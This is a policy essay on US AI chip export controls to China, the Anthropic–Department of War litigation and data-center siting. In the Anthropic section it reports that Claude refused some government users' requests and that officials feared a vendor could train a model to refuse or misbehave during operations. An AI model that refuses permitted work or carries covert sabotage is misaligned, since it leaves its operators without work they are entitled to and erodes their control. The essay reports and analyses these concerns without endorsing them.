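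1. Nvidia applies to Commerce, naming the chip, the quantity and the buyer. It needs a license even though a Taiwanese factory makes the chips, because American export rules follow American technology abroad.
2. Commerce consults the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which normally have 30 days to respond.
3. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee for Export Policy, whose chair comes from Commerce. A department that loses there can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the president.
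4. Commerce refuses the license or grants it, usually with conditions.

Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that Commerce approved the Alibaba order, but the records still listed it as "not shipped". Congress had no vote at any stage.

### The chips that Commerce approved

Trump announced the H200 decision in a post, writing that Nvidia could sell only to "approved customers" and that "25% will be paid to the United States of America", according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 act forbids fees for license applications, so the government needs another way to collect the money, such as a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. The payment also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it should judge mainly on security grounds.

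Between December and May, Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor, asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies. By May 11, 2026, Commerce had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, across 21 applications. The public learned this only on November 19, when Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the 2018 act to publish the records. The committee announced the release in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

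Tencent got approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchases, so selling chips to these companies was not illegal. Alibaba denies having military ties. Mast called two other companies in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, fake companies that smugglers use as fronts.

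The records are good evidence of how freely Commerce used its discretion, but they don't show that China's computing power grew. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. It is unclear how many arrived in between.

### Megaspeed and the overseas data centers

Chinese companies also rent time on American chips abroad. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, Miller cites estimates that rented foreign chips supply a fifth of Chinese technology companies' AI computing power and could supply a third in 2027. Tencent reportedly signed a $1.2 billion contract with a data center in Japan. The contract was legal because the chips never entered China.

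Megaspeed, a Singapore company, ran data centers in Malaysia, apparently for such customers. It was a major buyer of Nvidia chips and was accused of helping supply restricted ones to China. Commerce agents investigated it for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and in late 2025 the case went to the Justice Department, according to New York Times reporting that Lau and colleagues summarize. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't show that Nvidia got the investigation stopped, because agents also hand cases to prosecutors when they think they have found a crime. On November 23, 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a license to send them controlled American products.

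A week earlier, Commerce had issued an interim rule on overseas data centers, which took effect on November 19. Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that suppliers now need a license for certain shipments to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Operators can also need a license to start serving such companies with chips they already have. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted tighter rules, according to Miller. The journalist Maggie Eastland reports that his department acted at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. So although the 2018 act gives Commerce authority over licensing, other parts of the executive branch could still push the department to change course.

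The rule regulates rentals indirectly, by controlling the chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the Commerce Department require a license for remote access itself.

### Whether selling chips helps or hurts the American lead

People on both sides of the argument over chip sales want the United States to stay ahead of China.

Supporters of sales argue that Chinese companies that build on American chips will also use American software and stay dependent on both, while their payments fund American research. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares today's proposals to restrict chip sales to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles to keep American technology from China's military. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American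 parts and advertising that fact, which damaged the American industry. He sees the same thing starting with chips, and cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

Opponents of sales argue that computing power limits how many advanced models a country can train and run, and that China is short of it. Miller attributes part of the American lead to privileged access to chips, and points out that American companies have spent billions of dollars on chips since the government first restricted sales to China in 2022. Chinese companies rent large amounts of computing power abroad, which is evidence that they can't get enough at home.

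The satellite comparison is helpful but imperfect, because China will probably find it harder to replace American chips than Europeans found it to replace American satellite parts. Advanced chips are made with specialized machines that only a few companies, mostly American, Dutch and Japanese, can build. This difficulty strengthens the case for denying China chips only if the United States and its allies also restrict the machines.

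Huawei's growth doesn't settle the matter either, because China wants its own chip industry whether or not Nvidia can sell there, and it might have supported Huawei just as much with H200s on the market. The House sponsors of the AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the bills to restrict sales, evidently didn't know whether the Chinese Communist Party would cut back its own chip effort if Chinese companies could buy American chips. Their bill would require the administration to report to Congress on that question and would block all covered sales until it submitted the report.

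The main question is whether American chips would replace Huawei's or add to them. The 879,868 approved chips are about one and a half times what Huawei shipped in six months. If Chinese companies had bought them instead of Huawei's, Huawei would have lost much of its market, as supporters of sales hope. If they had bought both, China's supply from these sources would have been about two and a half times Huawei's alone, ignoring differences in the chips' power. The applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that demand far exceeded what Huawei could supply, so most of the American chips would probably have added to China's supply. Applicants may have asked for more than they expected to get, but on this evidence denying the sales seems better for preserving the American lead over the next year or two. The effect over ten years is much harder to predict.

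The argument that sales to China fund research is stronger for some companies than for others. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, and has told investors not to expect any revenue from China, Eastland reports. It would be hard to argue that Nvidia needs Chinese money to pay for its next chip. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so it has much more to lose.

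Supporters also see China's dependence on American chips as a source of leverage. But this leverage only works if the United States is willing to threaten to cut off the supply, and a Chinese company that expects to lose access has a reason to look for another supplier now.

### The defeat of the GAIN AI Act

Banks had already tried to limit the president's discretion in 2025. His GAIN AI Act would have let American customers buy AI chips before Nvidia could send them to China. The Senate passed it, according to Banks's office, but Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, to remove it from the final defense bill. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* notes that the act was dropped after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. The administration cleared H200 sales weeks later.

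Banks told Huang at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Huang had called it "detrimental" to the United States in 2025. At the hearing, he said the highest-end chips should go to American companies and that he did not remember making the earlier comment.

Banks's office says the administration put the act's core principles into its January 2026 rule on H200 exports. If so, Banks got some of the policy he wanted, but the administration can still rewrite the rule. The episode also weakens the idea that Congress would be tougher than the president on chip sales, because Nvidia persuaded Congress too.

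### Thirty days to pass a law

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House on December 18, 2025, in response to the H200 decision, and his committee approved it 42–2 in January. As introduced, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would make Commerce send two congressional committees a copy of the license application at least 30 days before approving any sale of advanced AI chips to China or certain other countries. Commerce could not issue the license if Congress enacted a joint resolution against it within those 30 days.

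A joint resolution becomes law the same way a bill does, so it goes to the president to sign or veto. Congress can't avoid this step. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and sending it to the president. The House had ordered the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, whom immigration officials had allowed to stay, under a statute that let either chamber cancel such decisions by its own vote.

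FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the OVERWATCH Act, compares the act's review process to the one Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. Until *Chadha*, though, the arms-sale statute let Congress block a sale without the president's agreement. Congress rewrote the statute in 1986 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

Suppose the House bill is law and Commerce sends the committees its papers for the Alibaba order on Monday, March 1, 2027. The president wants the sale and uses the full ten days, not counting Sundays, that the Constitution gives him to act on a bill.

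- **March 1:** The committees receive the papers.
- **March 16:** Both chambers have passed the resolution and sent it to the president.
- **March 27:** On the last of his ten days, the president vetoes it.
- **March 30:** This is the last day for both chambers to override him.
- **March 31:** Commerce can issue the license.

Congress would therefore have only about 15 of the 30 days to pass the resolution, which would leave two working days for the override votes. In the Senate, the fast procedure for arms sales would apply, so opponents could not filibuster the resolution. In the House, the fast procedure would start only after the committee had sent the resolution to the floor, so a chair who favored the sale could block the resolution by keeping it in committee. Congress could still pass a law after the deadline, but the chips might already be in China by then.

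Congress would find it harder to get enough votes than to act in time. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators. A president could therefore complete a sale with the support of only 146 representatives or 34 senators. Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution of disapproval. In 2019, both chambers passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

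Another part of the House bill might have stopped more sales. Commerce would have to certify that a buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support the Chinese military, even indirectly, and that safeguards existed to enforce this. That would be hard to certify for Alibaba while the Pentagon lists it as a military company. Commerce would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce the American advantage in installed computing power. Read literally, this would rule out almost any sale, since every chip installed in China reduces that advantage a little. But an administration determined to sell could sign the certifications anyway, and it's unclear who could challenge them in court.

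### A ban written into statute

In the Senate, Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced their own version in April 2026. U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) keeps the 30 days' notice for less advanced chips, but its section on that notice doesn't include a resolution of disapproval. Under the bill, Commerce "shall deny all licenses" for the most advanced chips.

The Senate bill would ban chips with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more. This measure is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. By the manufacturers' specifications, an H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total is about 15,800 (990 × 16). The total is about 20,900 for AMD's MI325X and about 36,000 for a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The two chips that Commerce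 had been approving, the H200 and the MI325X, are both below the limit, though the MI325X is only just below it.

The limit drops from 21,000 to 4,800 for chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, and these chips also face limits on how densely their processing power is packed. Nvidia therefore couldn't design a new chip for China that scored 20,000.

A ban and a review give very different results when the president and Congress disagree.

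| | 30-day review in the House bill | Ban in statute |
|---|---|---|
| If Congress does nothing | Commerce can issue the license | Commerce must refuse it |
| Stopping a sale the president wants | Two thirds of both chambers, to override a veto | No further vote |
| Allowing a sale | No vote | A new law, which usually needs 60 senators |
| Senators who can decide the outcome | 34 can protect the sale by upholding a veto | 41 can protect the ban by filibustering its repeal |

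A president who licensed a chip that Congress had banned would be acting in the category where Justice Jackson considered presidential power weakest. Congress could also have required its own approval before each sale, which *Chadha* allows. The president would then have to win Congress's support for each sale, and no chip would be permanently banned, but members would have to vote on individual orders.

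A ban passed by Congress would be harder to adjust than a Commerce rule when circumstances change. Commerce's November rule took effect three days after the department issued it, while Congress had been working on the OVERWATCH Act for most of a year. The ban's technical limits will become outdated, and under the Senate bill Commerce couldn't revise them until two years after it had sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. A president could also no longer offer chip sales in negotiations, for instance in return for China keeping its rare-earth controls suspended.

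A ban on Blackwell chips would change little today, because Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get them. But it would stop him, or a later president, from trading them away in a deal. That is the last objection above, but it is also much of the reason for the ban. How persuasive it is depends on whether one worries more about a bad deal or a missed good one. The H200 approvals make it reasonable to worry about a bad deal, since the administration took a share of the revenue and approved sales to companies on the Pentagon's list.

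Chip exports directly affect how much computing power China has, so the race argument fits them better than it fits most state AI laws. But to justify moving the decision to Congress, members must also argue that presidents will keep making concessions that Congress would refuse. Congress's record on the GAIN AI Act offers only mild evidence that it would.

### The chip provisions of the 2027 defense bill

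In July 2026, Banks got a revised version of his bill, with an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips, into the Senate's draft defense bill. The draft also included the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, and Beijing denounced all three measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's (2026) *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. But Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the draft over the war with Iran and the size of the budget, and on July 22 the House passed its own defense bill, 219–206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House bill had no comparable chip provisions.

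In the fall, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip limits to the final bill. On December 1, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, Huang acknowledged in closed-door testimony that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but said the company had obeyed the law.

The affair has no bearing on whether chip sales help the United States. Chip diversion matters mainly as a reason for better enforcement, and banning legal sales could even make smuggling more profitable.

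On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the lawmakers whose approval the three measures needed to go into the final bill. Eastland's sources said that they had survived with few changes:

- **AI OVERWATCH Act:** It bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and tries to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centers.
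- **Chip Security Act:** It tells Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips that go abroad.
- **MATCH Act:** It restricts sales of chipmaking machines to China. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply the controls to foreign companies such as ASML. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, so companies would now need American permission instead.

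Chipmakers had objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But on November 30, Nvidia said it would require some overseas customers to use its software to track where their chips are. That weakens the objection, though tracking chips in a cooperative customer's data center is easier than building a tracker that a smuggler can't disable.

The negotiators had not published the bill's text by December 4, so it was unclear whether the House's resolution of disapproval had survived or exactly which chips the ban covered. Lau and colleagues described an earlier revision as a permanent ban, so the sponsors may have shortened the ban during the negotiations.

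The three measures are not yet law, so Commerce still decides on chip sales to China. Senate Majority Leader John Thune wants to pass the defense bill in one package with government funding, which runs out on December 11 (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026). Some Democrats want the package to cut off money for the war with Iran, and that dispute could still keep it from passing. Trump would find it hard to veto the defense bill over chips. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said that Trump needs the military spending and will have to sign the bill with almost anything in it (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). If the ban takes effect in mid-December and lasts only 18 months, it will expire in June 2028, about seven months before the end of Trump's term.

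## Anthropic and the Department of War

In March 2026, the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, began removing Anthropic's Claude models from its systems after the company refused to allow two military uses. The dispute was about whether a private supplier may limit how the armed forces use its product, and what the government may do to a supplier that insists on such limits.

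### The contract and the two limits

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department used a version called Claude Gov, on looser terms than those for ordinary customers. These terms allowed offensive hacking operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The second phrase refers to a model that could identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met, and launch the strike by itself.

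In the fall of 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets on its own, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency that can legally buy records of Americans' movements has never had enough analysts to study everyone in them, but a model could. Because that surveillance could be legal, a promise to stay within the law would not have met his concern.

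On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" wording in all its contracts for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and said other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats seem hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to the military's systems and the second implies that it is essential to them.

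Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", but gave the Department of War and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

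Negotiations continued anyway. Emil Michael, the under secretary handling them, wrote a memo on March 2 calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On March 4, the day the company received its formal designation, he emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The two sides didn't reach a deal, and on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts.

### The power to exclude a supplier

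Anthropic needed two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two statutes. Both let officials keep a supplier's products out of government systems because of "supply chain risk", but they define the risk differently and send challenges to different courts.

Congress wrote the older law, section 3252, because it worried that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack through counterfeit parts or malicious code. The department's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The newer law, section 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

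| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Secretary of War | The head of an agency |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
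| Required written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | To congressional committees, explaining which less intrusive measures the secretary considered | To the company, beforehand unless the need is urgent |
| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
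| Result so far | Anthropic won | The government won |

Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" went much further than excluding Anthropic from government systems. Read literally, it would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory basis for it.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She held mainly that the government had retaliated against the company for speech that the First Amendment protects. Anthropic's limits had been in its terms for two years, and officials raised a supply-chain risk only after the disagreement reached the press. Trump and Hegseth then acted the day after Amodei publicly refused. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic had "delivered a master class in arrogance and betrayal".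 Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly, but Lin held that it had not proved this. She also held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the ban, because officials had shown no emergency.

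Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, then compared its claim with the evidence. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access a model once the department has deployed it, can't see what users type, and can't replace a model without the department's approval. The government offered nothing to rebut this and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train a future version to misbehave. Lin answered that any developer could do that, since nobody can fully inspect a large model, and that Anthropic differed only in that officials said they no longer trusted it.

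She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" and found that the government's other dealings with the company did not fit a real fear of sabotage. Besides Michael's email, she cited news reports that the NSA, part of the same department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

Lin held that Hegseth had also misused section 3252, which is aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. Hegseth had not explained to Congress which milder measures he had considered. The department's rules also required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

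According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), Lin canceled the designation and made her temporary order permanent. But she did not require the department to buy anything from Anthropic, and she rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using a product. Her ruling leaves open the possibility that a president could give a similar order for a legitimate reason, such as a real security flaw.

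The government had already appealed her March order, and both sides had agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. By mid-October there had been no further action in the California case, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Washington court was more deferential from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Anthropic had said it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and weighed it against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war.

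On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Katsas therefore found it reasonable for the department to worry that a weapon or defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

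Lin had considered similar incidents and judged them minor. The refusals she examined came from the commercial version of Claude used by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The question about the operation came from one executive speaking to a software vendor, and Amodei had assured the department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection. Her account doesn't entirely remove the concern, because although Anthropic can't enforce its contract inside a model the department already has, it could train the next one to refuse.

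The two rulings on the statutes are compatible because section 3252 covers only risks from "an adversary", while section 4713 covers risks from "any person". Katsas read "manipulate" to include training a model to refuse tasks, whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Frontier developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a biological weapon, so nearly all of them would meet the definition under that reading. A company's main protection would then be the requirements that exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure would work, but the court was willing to accept the secretary's word on both.

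The judges do disagree about free speech. Katsas held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI. The timing partly supports him, since Hegseth made his threat in a private meeting about that term, two days before Amodei's statement. But in California, government lawyers had said that Anthropic might tamper with a model regardless of what the contract allowed, which implies that accepting the term would not have removed the risk. Even if Katsas is right, the refused term explains only why the department would stop using Claude, not why Trump also banned it from agencies such as the housing regulator. That wider ban was at issue in Lin's case but not in Katsas's.

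Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not believe Congress had intended that. Her account of why Congress passed the law is persuasive, but Katsas's reading of the words "any person" is stronger, because Congress could have limited them to adversaries, as it had in the earlier statute.

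On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company said in its petition that the majority had excused the lack of advance notice because a response from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's decision. If so, the right to notice protects a company least when the official has already made up his mind. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed a rehearing on November 18. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

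For now, Lin's order protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies. But the government "only had to win once", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) puts it, and the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it.

### How little the government said about China

The rivalry with China was marginal to the government's case. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned it in his post, and it does not appear in the parts of Michael's memo that Lin quoted. China comes up in her opinion only through an earlier case about Hesai, which the department had labeled a Chinese military company. The officials based their arguments on the chain of command and the needs of troops in combat, and the conflict that concerned the D.C. Circuit in April was the war with Iran.

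Anthropic's supporters put more emphasis on global competition. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing partly that Anthropic's position strengthens the American advantage in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

A simpler version of that argument is that Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model in December, and a military worried mainly about falling behind China would normally want access to it. The department could reply that a model it can't rely on in combat is no advantage, however well it scores. That reply depends on how likely Claude is to refuse a legitimate order. The department had used Claude for about two years, and Lin could find only praise for its performance.

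The administration also raised opposite concerns about Anthropic's models. In March the Department of War objected to the restrictions on Claude. The Commerce Department's June export controls reflected a worry that users might get around such restrictions, as FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* notes. Both concerns can be reasonable, since one is about soldiers and the other about hostile users, but together they left the company with no obvious way to satisfy the government as a whole.

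### Elected officials, suppliers and Congress

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, was the only outside group to file a brief for the government before the D.C. Circuit's ruling. It argued that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). On this view, a vendor that can withhold or alter a critical tool creates a risk even if it means no harm. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made a similar point in April: "Military authority and operational control belong to the Commander-in-Chief" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

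This is a strong principle, and Amodei said he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. It also matters in practice, because no commander would want an operation to depend on a call to a company for permission. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to make such a call, in real time, to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits.

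But the principle only gives the department a reason to reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier, and OpenAI was ready within hours. A company that declines to sell a product for a particular use isn't commanding the armed forces. If every capable developer insisted on the same limits, a few executives would in effect be setting military policy, and the government would have a better argument for compulsion. Even then, the Defense Production Act would be a more honest way to compel them than a finding that they were potential saboteurs.

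If the aim is for elected officials to decide, Congress has at least as good a claim as the secretary of war, because the Constitution gives it the power to make rules for the armed forces. Anthropic's contractual limits applied only to its own models, so they stopped protecting anyone once the department switched to another company's model. A statute would bind the department whichever model it used, and no official could punish a company for limits that Congress had set.

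Congress would probably need to treat the two limits differently. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly that Claude isn't reliable enough yet, so a ban could expire after a few years or end when a weapon passed a specified test. His objection to mass surveillance gets stronger as models improve, because a better model can be used to learn more about more people from the same records. The surveillance rule should therefore be permanent. It would also have to define mass surveillance, since the department fairly complains that a phrase like that in a contract leaves its officers unsure what is allowed.

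Congress has not yet passed a law aimed at either use. A 2023 department directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in autonomous weapons, but a secretary can rewrite it. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House and Senate versions of the 2027 defense bill as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate's version relies heavily on reporting requirements and on restricting officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Congress could learn from such measures when a military AI system has failed, but they would not establish which uses are off limits.

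The final defense bill is expected to restrict chip sales and could still limit military AI. Without such a limit, "all lawful uses" will mean whatever existing surveillance law and the department's own rules allow.

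## Data centers: who decides where they are built and who pays

Companies train and run frontier models in data centers. A conventional data center once needed 10 or 20 megawatts of electricity, but developers now ask for hundreds of megawatts within a couple of years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand* (2026). A large nuclear reactor produces roughly 1,000 megawatts, or one gigawatt. Towns, counties and states, not federal officials, decide whether a company can build a data center on a particular piece of land and what the local utility charges it. People who want to build faster than China therefore often have to argue about zoning and electricity rates.

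Mike Sommers, who heads the American Petroleum Institute, an oil and gas trade group, said in Fox News' *Rapid rise of AI puts new urgency on Congress* that China was expanding its grid on a historic scale, that neither Washington nor the states were making a similar effort, and that Congress should start by speeding up permits. Trump said "China could not be happier" about opposition to new infrastructure, CBS News reported. In November 2026 he wrote that "China will take any Data Center that we don't want", according to The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*.

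That second claim is unlikely to be literally true. An American company that one town turns away will usually try another town, and export controls limit the chips it could install in China. It might build in a third country, though Trump threatened days after the midterm elections to penalize American companies that build data centers overseas, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. A stronger version of his argument is that the United States will add computing power more slowly if enough towns refuse. The American lead looks largest in computing power, and China has far more electricity to help it catch up.

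### The approvals for a one-gigawatt site

Suppose a company wants to build a one-gigawatt data center on farmland outside a small Ohio town. It plans to buy power from the grid, and the new transmission line to the site would cross a national forest.

| Body | What it decides | Can it stop the project? |
|---|---|---|
| The town, through its zoning board, council or voters | Whether the land can hold a data center | Yes, by refusing to rezone the land |
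| Ohio's utility regulators | What the local utility charges the site, and whether new power lines can go ahead | Rarely, but they can make it expensive or late |
| PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C. | Whether the grid can carry the extra load, and which upgrades must come first | It can delay the connection until the upgrades are ready |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | PJM's rules and the price of interstate transmission | Not directly, but rejecting PJM's rules can slow every project in the region |
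| US Forest Service | Whether the line can cross the forest | It can block the route, but not the data center |

The company can get around most of these bodies. It could reroute the line, or build its own power plant and take less from the grid, though the plant would need state permits. But it can avoid the town's decision only by building elsewhere.

The council's approval may not be enough either. In February 2026 the council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the November ballot, and about 80 percent of voters chose to overturn them, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). By then the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed.

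A town loses much of its power over a project once the permits are issued, because state law often protects approvals a developer already holds (National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*). The protection isn't complete. In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a data center ban by 86 percent to 14, and it covered at least one project that was nearly ready for construction (CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*).

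### What the administration asked of federal agencies

Trump began with federal permits. In July 2025 he signed Executive Order 14318, which told agencies to speed up their reviews of large data centers and to offer federal land for them. The order does little for a site on private farmland. His December 2025 order requested a preemption bill that would leave out data center infrastructure, apart from "generally applicable permitting reforms". Neither order overrides local zoning, but AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* treats the exception for permitting reforms as a sign that the administration wants to override state and local authority over data centers.

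In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright proposed that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulate how large electricity users connect to the interstate grid, a process that states and utilities had mostly run. FERC responded on June 18, 2026, by telling six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large users or propose new ones. It defined a large user as a new customer with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one site, according to National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection*.

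FERC's action stopped short of what the administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). FERC claimed exclusive authority over how grid operators study requests for transmission service, but declined to decide what other authority it has over large electricity users (Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development*). It left siting, retail service and retail rates to the states.

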